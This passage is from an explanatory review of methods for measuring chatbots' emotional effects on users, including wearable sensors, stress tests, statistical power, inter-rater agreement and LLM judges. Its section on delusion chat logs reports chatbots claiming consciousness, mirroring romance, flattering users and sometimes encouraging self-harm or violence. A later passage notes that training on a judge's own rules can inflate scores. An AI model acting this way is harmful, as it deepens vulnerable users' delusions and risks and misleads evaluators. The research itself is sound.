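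These can be very different numbers. Suppose that distress triggers a skin response 70% of the time, that other causes do so 40% of the time, and that 10% of replies distress the reader. These figures are invented. Out of 1,000 replies, 100 cause distress and 70 of those trigger a response. The other 900 trigger 360 responses. The chance that a given response means distress is therefore

70 / (70 + 360) ≈ 16%

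An alarm that went off at every skin response would be wrong about five times out of six. If a well-controlled experiment used silence, stillness and replies of equal length to reduce other causes of skin responses from 40% to 10%, the alarm would be right 44% of the time. Cacioppo and Tassinary distinguished signals that indicate a state in any setting from those that do so only in a particular one. A skin response might be decent evidence of distress in a carefully designed experiment but poor evidence of it on a bus.

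Comparing groups avoids some of the difficulty. With the first set of invented rates, the share of replies that trigger a skin response is

0.4 + 0.3 × (share of replies that cause distress)

If a bodily response follows 70% of distressing replies and 40% of other replies, a chatbot that distresses people with 10% of its replies will trigger a response 43% of the time, and one that distresses them with 30% will do so 49% of the time. Researchers who knew the 70% and 40% rates could divide the 6-point gap by the difference between those rates, 0.3, to recover the 20-point difference in distress, without knowing which replies had caused it. This works only if other causes of the response are equally common with both chatbots. If the second chatbot also writes longer or more surprising replies, researchers will wrongly attribute the effect of those differences to distress.

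*Differentiating Physical and Psychological Stress Using Wearable Physiological Signals and Salivary Cortisol* (2026) shows how one signal can have two causes. Average heart rate rose from 68 to 176 beats per minute during exercise, but only to 97 during a psychological stress test. Cortisol barely changed in the exercise session but rose some time after the stress test. Someone with only the heart rate data would have concluded that the exercise was far more stressful.

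The labels that commercial devices use can obscure this sort of inference. The ring in Shimgekar and colleagues' study classifies some minutes of the day as "high stress". Wearers had more of these minutes after the first sessions, although their own stress ratings fell. The researchers suspect that the ring was still adjusting to each wearer, and they cite evidence that bodily and emotional stress responses correspond only weakly.

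Using several signals at once would help more if each emotion had its own bodily pattern. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* calls this idea the fingerprints hypothesis. Its supporters expect the pattern for anger or fear to vary from one instance to the next but remain recognisable, just as impressions of a person's fingerprint vary but still identify that person.

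Two large reviews disagree about whether each emotion has a distinct bodily pattern. Sylvia Kreibig (2010) examined 134 publications and concluded that emotions differ considerably in their bodily patterns, especially if one separates subtypes such as sadness with and without crying. Erika Siegel and colleagues (2018) statistically combined the results of 202 studies and found that bodily changes were common during emotions, but their pattern did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another. Kreibig mainly tallied the direction in which each signal changed, while Siegel and colleagues accounted for how large the changes were and how much they varied. Their method is the better guide to whether a researcher could identify an emotion from a new recording.

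Researchers have not settled whether bodily signals can distinguish emotions. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* found that certain bodily states appeared more often during some emotional film clips than others. Its participants, all healthy older adults, saw the clips in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed to the differences. Brain activity is also hard to match to specific emotions. According to *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses*, the amygdala plays a part in fear and the insula in disgust, but activity in these regions is neither necessary nor sufficient for the feelings. If researchers struggle to tell emotions apart after films chosen to provoke them, a wristband is unlikely to distinguish emotions after a short chatbot response.

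### Agents that express emotion

*Effects of Emotional Expressiveness of a Female Digital Human on Loneliness, Stress* (Loveys, Sagar and colleagues, 2021) tested how people react to emotional expression in Holly, an animated woman on a laptop screen. For 15 minutes, 198 adults in Auckland exchanged increasingly personal information with her, from their names to the last time they had felt lonely. Holly's answers were scripted. The researchers randomly varied her face (emotional, neutral or absent) and her voice (emotional or neutral), and a wristband recorded participants' skin conductance, heart rate and skin temperature.

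Among the 170 people with usable recordings, skin conductance averaged 3.07 with the emotional voice and 1.71 with the neutral one (p = 0.03). Heart rate and skin temperature did not differ significantly. People rated Holly as more caring when she used the emotional voice, but they felt less supported after talking to her (an average of 59 out of 100, compared with 66 for the neutral voice). The skin data alone could have been mistaken for evidence of a warmer, more engaging conversation. Loveys and colleagues acknowledge that higher skin conductance may reflect either excitement or fear.

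The skin result is also fragile. In the emotional-voice group the standard deviation was 5.38, well above the average, so a few people who sweated heavily may account for much of the difference. The analysis used each person's average over the whole conversation without subtracting a baseline. Men had higher skin conductance than women overall, but the effect of the voice did not differ significantly between the sexes, even though the paper's abstract links the increase to men in particular.

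In *Empathetic Conversational Agents*, Saffaryazdi, Gunasekaran and colleagues (2025) had 23 participants talk about emotional pictures with two versions of a digital human. One version responded neutrally. The other estimated the participant's emotion every five seconds from EEG, skin and pulse signals, and mirrored it in its face and words. Participants rated the second version as more empathetic.

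The EEG measures did not differ between the versions, perhaps because talking added noise to the recordings. Heart rate variability was higher with the empathetic version, which the researchers take as a sign that people were regulating their emotions better. Skin responses were also larger, which they take as a sign of greater arousal, possibly from enjoyment. But they also report that some participants felt nervous and found empathy from a machine weird, which could equally explain the skin responses.

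Thirteen measures of heart rate variability differed significantly, but many of them are nearly the same calculation on the same heartbeats, so they are weaker evidence than thirteen independent results would be. The average gap between beats was also longer, and a slower heart tends to show more variability anyway. The empathetic version also followed a different script, so mirroring may not have caused the differences.

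The study's most useful result may be the accuracy of its emotion program. The program's estimates of arousal, as high or low, matched people's reports 69% of the time. Even with three kinds of sensor in a quiet laboratory, its estimates of valence, or how pleasant the conversation felt, matched only 57% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

### Talking to a person or a chatbot

In *Physiologically Stressful, Socially Connecting*, Proctor, Birmingham and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 297 people to talk to a person, talk to a chatbot or take part in a control condition. Heart rate variability fell in both kinds of conversation. Talking to a person reduced loneliness and increased feelings of connection more than talking to a chatbot did. The researchers propose that socialising takes short-term physical effort, which they call "social activation energy", and that talking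 to a person brings greater benefits in return.

That may be right, but conversation also requires people to concentrate and, if spoken, changes their breathing. Either could lower heart rate variability without any emotional strain. The result also complicates Saffaryazdi and colleagues' interpretation of higher variability as a good sign, because variability fell during the conversations that helped most with loneliness. A researcher with only the heart data would not have known that one kind of conversation left people feeling less lonely than the other.

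A smaller study, *Moods, Bots, and Bodies*, did find a bodily difference between human and AI partners. Thirty university students wore sensors while brainstorming for 25 minutes with either a human teacher or a chatbot. Mood improved in both groups, but positive mood rose more with the teacher. The chatbot group reported more stress and discouragement and had higher cardiovascular activation when the signal was summed over the whole session. The groups did not differ in how the signals changed over time.

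A cumulative total is hard to interpret unless researchers subtract each person's resting level, because someone whose heart always beats fast will score high even if nothing affects them. Groups this small are likely to differ in resting heart rate by chance. If individuals typically vary by 10 beats per minute, two random groups of 15 will differ by about 3 beats per minute on average before the conversation starts.

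The comparison also seems to have depended on one teacher. Nanyang Technological University's *What our body's response reveals about AI in the classroom* (2025) mentions a teacher who saw 15 students individually. Another teacher might have been less encouraging. Some students preferred the chatbot because they felt less judged, a reaction that a group average can easily hide.

### Reported changes without clear bodily ones

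In *Neural and Cognitive Impacts of AI*, Russell, Shah and colleagues (2025) had 20 young adults do four kinds of task with and without Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The tasks were reading comprehension, planning an event, writing a poem and explaining why an album or film was their favourite. With Copilot, participants reported less mental workload and more enjoyment on every task except the last. A wristband measured heart rate, heart rate variability and skin conductance, and a headband used near-infrared light to estimate blood oxygen in the front of the brain. None of these measures changed significantly with Copilot.

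People may have felt helped but worked just as hard, or the sensors may have been unable to detect the change. The headband registered higher activity on one side of the brain during the personal task than during reading or planning, so it could detect at least some mental differences. The wristband showed no significant differences between tasks, which makes its null result for Copilot less informative. Each set of recordings also lacked six people because of faults, errors and refusals to wear the equipment.

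The learning study reported positive skin results, but the evidence for them is weak. Its participants, aged 13 to 16, spent eight minutes learning about sustainability from ChatGPT and eight from a printed text. With ChatGPT, brief skin responses were larger (p = 0.094) and the overall skin conductance level was lower (p = 0.095). The study called both results significant because it set the limit for p at 0.1. Researchers normally require p to be below 0.05, which limits false alarms to one in twenty when there is no real effect.

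The researchers also chose the direction of each test after looking at the data. They had predicted that all five skin measures would be higher with ChatGPT. When the overall level turned out lower, they tested whether it was lower. A test that allowed for either direction would give p-values of about 0.19. If ChatGPT had no effect and the five measures were independent, this procedure would still have about a two in three chance of producing at least one "significant" result.

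The researchers connect larger skin responses with more positive feelings, though skin conductance mainly tracks arousal. Typing questions to a chatbot is also a more active task than reading a page, and that difference could have produced the responses. Students scored better on a quiz after using ChatGPT (p = 0.02), but they reported few differences between the two methods.

### Stress tests

Researchers can get a stronger bodily reaction by deliberately stressing people, and can then measure whether an AI system helps them recover. The standard method is the Trier Social Stress Test. Participants get five minutes to prepare, then spend five minutes in a mock job interview and five doing mental arithmetic, all in front of a panel trained to show no reaction. *Little evidence for a role of facial mimicry* notes that the test produces a stress response in about 80% of adults.

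*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) recommends measuring cortisol to test whether an artificial companion protects people from stress. Researchers would take saliva before and after a stressor, and score both the rise in cortisol and the recovery. Laboratories that can't analyse saliva could record skin conductance and heart rate variability instead. The procedure also requires researchers to first establish what the stressor and the companion each do alone, because a robot may be exciting or unsettling in its own right.

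This means comparing four groups. Suppose cortisol rises by 6 units after the stressor alone, by 1 with the companion alone, by 4 with both and by 0 with neither. The stressor adds 6 units without the companion (6 − 0) and 3 with it (4 − 1), so the companion halves the reaction. Comparing only the two stressed groups would give a reduction of 2 units instead of 3.

An earlier experiment lacked these comparisons. In *Measuring Physiological Markers of Stress During Conversational Agent Interactions* (2022), 21 people gave a stressful speech and then talked to a conversational agent that a person was secretly operating. Among the ten who also had a resting period, heart rate was about 4 beats per minute above the resting level during the speech and about 1 below it during the conversation. The researchers had expected talking to the agent to be stressful, but it did not appear to be. However,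 nobody gave the speech and then sat alone, so the agent may not have helped people calm down.

*Perceptions of simulated artificial intelligence in medical consultations* (Mayer, Swysen and colleagues, 2026) used bad news as the stressor. In a role-play, 163 healthy volunteers were told that they had tested positive for Huntington's disease, an inherited and incurable brain disorder. They heard this from a human doctor, in person or by video, or from what they believed was an AI doctor, either a text chatbot or a talking avatar. Hidden researchers operated both "AI" versions from a largely fixed script. Participants gave five saliva samples over the session.

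The supposed AI doctor was less stressful than the human doctors, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Stress ratings averaged 52.1 with the supposed AI and 63.5 with the human doctors. Cortisol fell in every group, but about one and a half times as steeply in the AI groups. It was falling from the start, so people had probably arrived tense, and the samples mostly reflect how quickly they recovered.

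The ratings and the hormone show the same difference, which is stronger evidence than either alone. The cause of the difference is less clear. People who found the role-play more believable reported more stress, and the AI groups found it slightly less believable, though not significantly so. Some may have taken the news less seriously. The study dates from 2022, when few participants would have had a fluent conversation with an AI system. The less stressful consultation was also not always the better one, as people who used the text chatbot later answered 86% of the multiple-choice questions about the consultation correctly, compared with 96% after a video call.

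### How small samples mislead

Most of these studies were too small to detect modest effects. Researchers usually express an effect as *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation among people. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16 / d²

people. The 1.96 comes from the threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. An effect of d = 0.5 needs 64 people per group, and an effect of d = 0.2, which psychologists conventionally call small, needs 400. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people.

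The same formula gives the smallest effect that a study of a given size could reliably detect. The figures below assume equal groups, and those for Proctor and colleagues' study also assume usable recordings from every participant.

| Study | People per group | Smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Proctor and colleagues | 99 | d = 0.40 |
| Loveys and colleagues, comparing voices | 85 | d = 0.43 |
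| Shimgekar and colleagues | 30 | d = 0.73 |
| *Moods, Bots, and Bodies* | 15 | d = 1.03 |

The emotional voice in Loveys and colleagues' trial raised skin conductance by about d = 0.33. Detecting an effect of that size reliably would take about 145 people per voice.

Small studies can exaggerate the effects they detect. Suppose the true effect is d = 0.2 and a study has 20 people per group. The result will be statistically significant only if the observed effect is about 0.64 or more. Fewer than one in ten such studies will reach that threshold, and those that do will exaggerate the effect at least threefold. If journals mostly publish significant results, readers will see a series of large effects but not the studies that found nothing.

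Testing each person under both conditions can greatly reduce the number of people needed, because individual differences in sweating or heart rate largely cancel out. The total is then roughly 16 × (1 − r) / d², where d is the standardized effect size and r is the correlation between people's readings in the two conditions. If r is 0.8, detecting an effect of d = 0.2 takes about 80 people instead of 800. But the effect of the first conversation has to wear off before the second, which is plausible for a brief skin response but not for comfort that lasts all evening.

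### Combining sensors with questions

Sensors are most useful for showing when something happened. If a chatbot spends 20 minutes challenging someone's beliefs about a breakup, ratings before and after can't show whether one remark caused a spike of arousal that later faded. Asking for ratings every minute would disrupt the conversation and might change the reaction, as Kassam and Mendes found with angry volunteers. A continuous recording can pinpoint the spike, and a few well-timed questions can then show whether it was unpleasant.

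Wearing sensors affects people's experience, though, because electrodes and headbands remind them that someone is watching for a reaction, much as Orne and Scheibe's alarm button did.

A sensor also can't show whether a reaction was good for someone, or even whether it was welcome. If the bereaved woman's skin conductance jumps when the chatbot mentions her father, the researcher still has to ask whether she was glad to see his name.

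## Coding transcripts: experts, classifiers and LLM judges

Researchers can study the transcript of a chatbot conversation after it ends, without attaching electrodes to the user or asking them to rate anything. In expert coding, trained people label transcripts or recordings according to written rules, for example by marking every message in which a user expresses despair. Language models can now apply such rules to far more conversations than people could read.

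Researchers can code the chatbot's messages with labels such as "acknowledges the user's loss", which are process measures. Coding the user's messages, for example as "expresses sadness", comes closer to measuring an outcome, though it captures only the feelings the user put into words. Much of the coding so far has been of the chatbot's messages, such as companion apps' replies to users who say goodbye.

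### How people code a conversation

Coders work from a codebook, which defines each code and gives examples of what does and doesn't count. "Expresses sadness" would be too vague by itself, because coders would disagree about a message like "I suppose that's how it goes". For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) began with 53 codes and cut them to 28 over several rounds of labelling messages and discussing disagreements. One of the 28 applies when a chatbot validates a user's violent feelings. This code excludes fiction, video games and metaphor, and the codebook gives "Your feelings are valid" as an example that doesn't count, because it isn't specific to violence or anger.

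Coders then practise on sample transcripts and compare their answers. After this practice, they label the study transcripts independently, without knowing which version of the chatbot produced each one, because a coder who expects the new version to be kinder may find more kindness in it.

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, followed these steps closely. They generated 90 conversations between chatbots and simulated users (language models playing people at varying levels of suicide risk). Three clinicians from a team of six rated each conversation on a 30-item form, without knowing which chatbot had taken part. The researchers checked agreement after every 30 conversations in case the clinicians' standards were drifting apart. They settled disputes by majority vote, except once, when all three clinicians differed and they used the psychologist's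 rating. Other teams settle disputes by discussion, which can correct a misreading but may also favour the most confident rater. Researchers should therefore calculate agreement from the labels raters gave before the discussion.

Blinding is harder when coders judge the user's feelings. A coder who has just read a warm reply may expect the user to sound calmer afterwards. Researchers can hide the chatbot's messages, but a user reply such as "yes, exactly" is hard to interpret without the message before it.

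If the woman had been on camera, researchers could also code her face. The usual method is the Facial Action Coding System, published by the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen in 1978. Coders record individual muscle movements, such as a lowered brow or raised lip corners. Working out what the person felt is a separate, harder step. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence and concluded that angry people scowl more often than chance would predict, but only about 30% of the time. People also scowl for many other reasons, so software that reports "anger" from a scowl will often be wrong.

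Facial expressions may be even less informative when someone is alone with a screen. Alan Fridlund (1991) found that people smiled more at a pleasant video when they watched with a friend, or believed a friend was watching elsewhere, than when they watched alone, although they reported being no happier. In speech, pitch and loudness tend to rise with arousal but are a poor guide to valence, so delight and panic can be hard to tell apart with software.

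### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two coders read the same 100 transcripts and flag those in which the user sounds distressed. Each flags 10, and they have 6 in common.

| | Coder B flags | Coder B doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A flags | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Coder A doesn't flag | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 92 transcripts out of 100, which sounds excellent. But two people who each flagged 10 transcripts at random would also agree most of the time, because they would both leave most transcripts unflagged. The chance that both flag a given transcript is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the chance that neither does is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so they would agree on 82% by luck. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a statistic, kappa, that removes this luck:

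kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56, so the coders achieved a little over half of the agreement possible beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. If each coder had flagged 50 transcripts and they had still agreed on 92, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.84. Raw agreement percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the researchers also report how often coders used each label.

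Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to more than two coders. Bentley and colleagues treat 0.70 as the minimum for reliable ratings, but any such threshold is a convention. All of these statistics measure only reliability, so two coders who both mistake dry humour for despair will still count as agreeing.

### Clinicians judging chatbot replies

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to users in serious distress. They judged that a new version of GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies than the older GPT-4o, depending on the topic. Pairs of experts agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI describes as fair reliability. That agreement corresponds to a kappa between 0.42 and 0.54 if the experts called half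 of the replies undesirable, but between 0.09 and 0.28 if they called only a fifth undesirable.

Newer studies with more detailed rules report better agreement. The clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study reached an alpha of 0.77. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes an earlier version of the same test, in which clinicians' ratings matched only 36% to 48% of the time. The two figures are different statistics, but the revised rules and the practice sessions probably improved agreement. All six clinicians in the later study worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, and may have shared habits that outside clinicians would not.

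In *DistressBench*, a Scale AI study, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) broke the judgment into smaller parts. Clinicians wrote 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, each with its own checklist of what a good reply should do. For a sample of 75 conversations, three clinicians independently marked whether the chatbot's final reply met each item, and the average kappa between pairs of clinicians was 0.64.

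| Study | What clinicians judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Whether a reply was desirable | 71–77% (raw) |
| *VERA-MH Concept Paper* | Five aspects of a conversation | 36–48% (raw) |
| Bentley and colleagues | Five aspects of a conversation, with revised rules | alpha 0.77 |
| Rein and colleagues | Whether the final reply met each item on a checklist | kappa 0.64 |

Coders agree more on some questions than on others. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) examined a five-code clinical codebook and found the highest agreement (0.82) on whether a reply pointed to a specific source of help, and the lowest (0.64) on whether it directly recognised the risk. Rein and colleagues' clinicians also had their lowest raw agreement on recognition. The researchers traced this to the lack of a written rule on whether a reply has to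 name the user's distress or can show that it has understood without naming it. A clearer codebook could settle that. Other disagreements seem to be about clinical judgment. When two of Bentley and colleagues' clinicians differed, the most common split was between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm", the two ends of the scale.

Rein and colleagues also asked clinicians to label conversations turn by turn, to find where a chatbot starts to go wrong. Agreement fell to about 0.03, barely above chance, and the researchers withdrew the analysis. So clinicians who can judge how a conversation ended may be unable to identify which reply caused harm. A skin sensor can at least show when arousal rose.

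A strict checklist can also make a result sound worse than it is. Rein and colleagues tested 25 models and found that, when a model fully recognised the crisis, 35% of conversations lacked at least one recommended step towards getting help. But of the 200 conversations with a missing step that they examined closely, 94.5% offered some way to reach a person. Checklist scores were also only weakly related to clinicians' overall view of whether a reply was adequate.

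Clinical training helps people notice things that users miss. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post once normally, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Both personas offered more comfort than the normal version, but the friend more often endorsed the user's account of who or what was to blame, while the therapist more often suggested another way of seeing it.

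Ordinary people rated the versions as similarly helpful and desirable. Even by majority vote, they spotted only 60% of the endorsements that two clinically trained raters had both identified.

These studies don't show whether the difference between the friend and the therapist affects how people feel. The people who wrote the Reddit posts never saw the replies, and the users in Bentley and colleagues' study were language models. Chi and colleagues suspect that endorsement can intensify distress, which is plausible, but they coded only the first reply to each post and didn't observe anyone's reaction to it.

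### Chat logs from people with delusions

Moore and colleagues coded chat logs from 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically, or from their families. Some came through the Human Line Project, which supports such users. The researchers kept only logs that showed signs of delusion, such as a user believing they had discovered faster-than-light travel or had woken up a conscious machine. One participant died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

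The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, too many to label by hand. The researchers built their codebook by reading through the logs, then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to apply it to every message. The 28 codes cover flattery, romance and friendship, threats of harm, delusional content and the user's mental health.

By this count, users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Chatbots claimed or implied that they had feelings or consciousness in 21.2% of theirs, and did so in all but one of the logs. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too. Conversations went on for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. Someone already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely both to declare love and to stay, so this doesn't show that romance kept people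 talking.

Two researchers checked all 81 messages that the model had flagged as suicidal and confirmed 69. Chatbots acknowledged the user's pain in 66% of cases, discouraged self-harm or pointed to help in 56%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%.

The researchers also confirmed 82 messages that expressed violent thoughts. The paper gives two figures for how often chatbots then encouraged violence, 33% in one place and 17% in another. The 17% figure may be a mistake, because it nearly matches the rate at which chatbots discouraged violence (16.7%).

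These percentages depend on how well the model applied each code, and its accuracy varied widely. The researchers labelled 20 messages for each code, half of them chosen because the model had flagged them. They upheld 13 of 14 flags for claims of sentience, but only 4 of 13 for telling users that they or their ideas had grand significance, which the model had found in 37.5% of chatbot messages. For facilitating self-harm and facilitating violence, they upheld 3 of 10 each. Flags may be more reliable right after a user has mentioned suicide, when such replies are more likely, but the true rates of encouragement could still be well below the published ones. The researchers didn't always agree with each other either. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.61 overall and 0.17 for grand significance.

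The study has no comparison group. Chatbots may flatter contented users just as much, in which case flattery alone would not explain the delusions. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, an older model. The logs are still strong evidence that chatbots repeatedly encouraged beliefs that were harming people. Journalists had investigated some of the cases, and their reporting matched the logs.

### Language models as coders

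An LLM judge is a language model that labels or scores conversations in place of a human coder. The Google DeepMind study, for example, used one to count manipulative cues. With good rules, judges can agree with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with each other. In Bentley and colleagues' study, agreement among the clinicians had an alpha of 0.77, and overall agreement was 0.76 when the researchers treated the judge as one more rater. The judge reached 0.81 against the clinicians' majority ratings, but a majority rating averages out some individual errors.

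Rein and colleagues tried 455 combinations of three judges and kept the one that agreed best with their clinicians, with an average kappa of 0.73. With so many combinations, the best score could have been partly luck, but agreement was nearly the same (0.726) on conversations they hadn't used to choose the combination.

LLM judges are often too lenient. In the *VERA-MH Concept Paper*, 88% of the judge's ratings were "Best Practice", compared with 46% of clinicians' ratings, and the judge never used the worst rating, which clinicians chose 7% of the time. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2026) compared four judges with human experts across 70,000 ratings and also found inflated scores. The judges were reliable on how informative a reply was, less precise on empathy and sometimes unreliable on safety. Even in Bentley and colleagues' study, different judges missed 15% to 23% of the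 cases that clinicians rated as potentially very harmful.

As with self-report, comparing two chatbots removes errors that affect both equally, but not errors that favour one style of reply. In *DistressBench*, longer replies scored higher, and the top model typically wrote 747 words, more than twice the norm. Adjusting for length moved it from first place to seventh. The adjustment may be too harsh, since naming a crisis line adds length, but a distressed person may not want to read such a long reply.

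Judges can also lose their value when developers train a model on the same rules the judge applies. OpenAI uses its written guides to ideal and undesirable replies both to train ChatGPT and to score it. In its automated tests, the new GPT-5 scored 92% for compliance on difficult mental health conversations, up from 27% for the previous version. Some of that improvement may come from the model learning what scores well under the guides, so the separate ratings by clinicians matter.

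Companies have also used automated coding to study ordinary use. Phang and colleagues built 25 classifiers, each a prompt that asks a language model a question, such as whether the assistant used a pet name. Five check a whole conversation for broad themes like loneliness or dependence. If one of these detects its theme, more specific classifiers check for signs in the user's messages, the assistant's messages or a single exchange. The researchers ran about 36 million classifications on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and found that a small number of heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content.

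No human read those conversations, which protected people's privacy but meant that nobody could check the labels against the conversations. The researchers had tested each classifier on a small set of internal examples, and found that the results correlated with users' survey answers.

For the 28-day trial, Phang and colleagues ran the detailed classifiers on each message and marked a conversation if any message triggered one. Longer conversations are therefore more likely to be marked by mistake. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 5% of five-message conversations and 63% of hundred-message ones. Heavy users could look more emotional just because they write more. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this bias and adjust for it in an appendix.

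Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) tried to measure how the sentiment of users' messages changed during a conversation. The researchers used Claude to find 131,484 conversations, out of about 4.5 million, in which people sought advice, coaching, counselling, companionship or roleplay. They then excluded roleplay and conversations with fewer than six user messages. A language model rated the sentiment of the user's first three and last three messages from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). On average, people ended slightly more positively than they began, and large changes in either direction were uncommon.

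Anthropic took this as a sign that Claude generally doesn't reinforce negative feelings, but cautioned that the analysis covers only language. Even with that caveat, the conclusion may be too generous, because people tend to open by describing a problem and then discuss solutions in more neutral terms, as Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote. People may also write when they feel worst and would have cheered up anyway, which the study couldn't rule out without a comparison group.

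The rating rules cause another problem. Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) reproduces the instructions, which tell the model to ignore the subject and rate only the expressed feeling. In the example given, the model should rate "I feel such peace thinking about death" as positive. A user who moved from panic to a calm wish to die would therefore count as having improved. Safety researchers most need to find such cases, but they are surely rare and would hardly affect an average over thousands of conversations.

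Anthropic validated the sentiment ratings against existing labels on film reviews and tweets. The model matched the labels on about 92% of one set of film reviews and 68% of the tweets. These results show that the model can identify tone, but they don't show that a change in tone reflects a change in feeling.

Its checks on other labels show why kappa is useful. Claude and human raters agreed 89.8% of the time on whether Claude had pushed back against the user, but pushback occurs in fewer than 10% of supportive chats. If it was equally rare in the checked conversations, chance agreement would be at least 82%, and kappa would be at most 0.43.

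### When most flags are wrong

Classifiers that look for rare events can set off mostly false alarms, much as skin responses did in the earlier example. Suppose 1% of conversations leave the user seriously distressed, and a classifier catches 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of the rest (its specificity). Out of 10,000 conversations:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
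| Seriously distressed | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not seriously distressed | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags, about 15%, are correct. The classifier flags 5.85% of conversations, nearly six times the true rate of 1%. The false flags also make the results understate relative differences between chatbots. If a second chatbot seriously distressed 2% of its users, the classifier would flag 6.7% of its conversations, so a doubling of real harm would look like an increase of about 15%.

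Researchers who know the classifier's error rates can correct the estimate. The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085 / 0.85 = 1%, which is the true rate.

When events are rare, a small error in specificity can greatly change the formula's estimate. The researchers would estimate a true rate of 2.2% if they assumed a specificity of 96%, but an impossible −0.2% if they assumed 94%. To estimate specificity to within one percentage point, they would need people to label about 1,800 conversations that contain no serious distress. The sensitivity and specificity must also hold for the conversations being studied. A classifier tested on obvious examples will probably do worse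 on ordinary chat, where people joke, write fiction and quote songs.

The correction can be large. Moore and colleagues validated the model on 280 messages drawn at random, ten for each code. The model applied the relevant code to 49 messages, and people agreed with only 19 of those (39%). It also missed 6 that people had labelled. Averaged over all the codes, the model's raw rate was therefore 17.5%, about twice the human rate of 8.9%.

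OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.05% contain signs of suicidal thoughts. At a true rate of 0.01%, about eleven of every twelve messages flagged by a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would be false positives. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change such figures, but it doesn't publish the classifiers' error rates alongside them, so outsiders can't correct the estimates for misclassification.

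To remove false alarms, researchers often have people check everything the classifier flags, as Moore and colleagues did for suicidal messages. This can't recover what the classifier missed. In the invented example, 10 distressed users remain among 9,415 unflagged conversations, and a researcher would have to read about 940 of them to find one.

### What people don't write

The most basic problem is that a transcript contains only what people typed, and better classifiers would not solve it. Suppose the bereaved woman reads the chatbot's condolences, writes "Thank you, that's kind" and closes the app. A coder could reasonably label her message as grateful. She may have felt comforted, or she may have found the reply hollow and been polite anyway, as people tend to be even with computers. She may also have been crying throughout. Even if six clinicians agreed perfectly on the label, they couldn't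 tell from the transcript which of these was true.

Coding is likely to work best when people express their feelings clearly. Bentley and colleagues' judge agreed with clinicians more closely when simulated users disclosed their suicidal thoughts openly than when they only hinted at them, though the subgroups were small. OpenAI acknowledges that signs of risk can be subtle, spread over many messages or hidden in ordinary chat.

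People who leave can distort the results further. For example, 100 upset people might each start a conversation, with an average sentiment of −0.4. A clumsy reply makes 30 of them feel worse, and they quit after two messages. The other 70 stay and end at an average of −0.2. An analysis limited to conversations with at least six messages, like Anthropic's, would show an improvement of 0.2 and leave out the 30 who felt worse. Researchers can report how many conversations end early and whether this differs between versions of a chatbot, but a short transcript doesn't show whether the person left upset or satisfied.

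Coding transcripts interrupts nobody, and people in deployed conversations aren't guessing what a researcher hopes to find. Researchers can also study harms they couldn't ethically cause. Moore and colleagues, for example, could examine cases where a vulnerable person's delusions had been encouraged for several months, which no ethics committee would allow as an experiment.

Some people also tell a chatbot things they tell nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Interviews with her family would have revealed her anxiety and poor sleep, but not those thoughts. When someone writes plainly about despair, and isn't writing fiction, the transcript is good evidence of distress, but a transcript without any despair is much weaker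 evidence that the person was all right.

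## Behaviour in experiments: staying, leaving and paying

A behavioural measure records what a person does, such as staying, leaving, paying or returning. The bereaved woman can type "Thank you, that's kind" without giving anything up. Researchers can learn something different by offering her a choice that does require her to give something up, such as spending ten more minutes with the chatbot when she had meant to go to bed.

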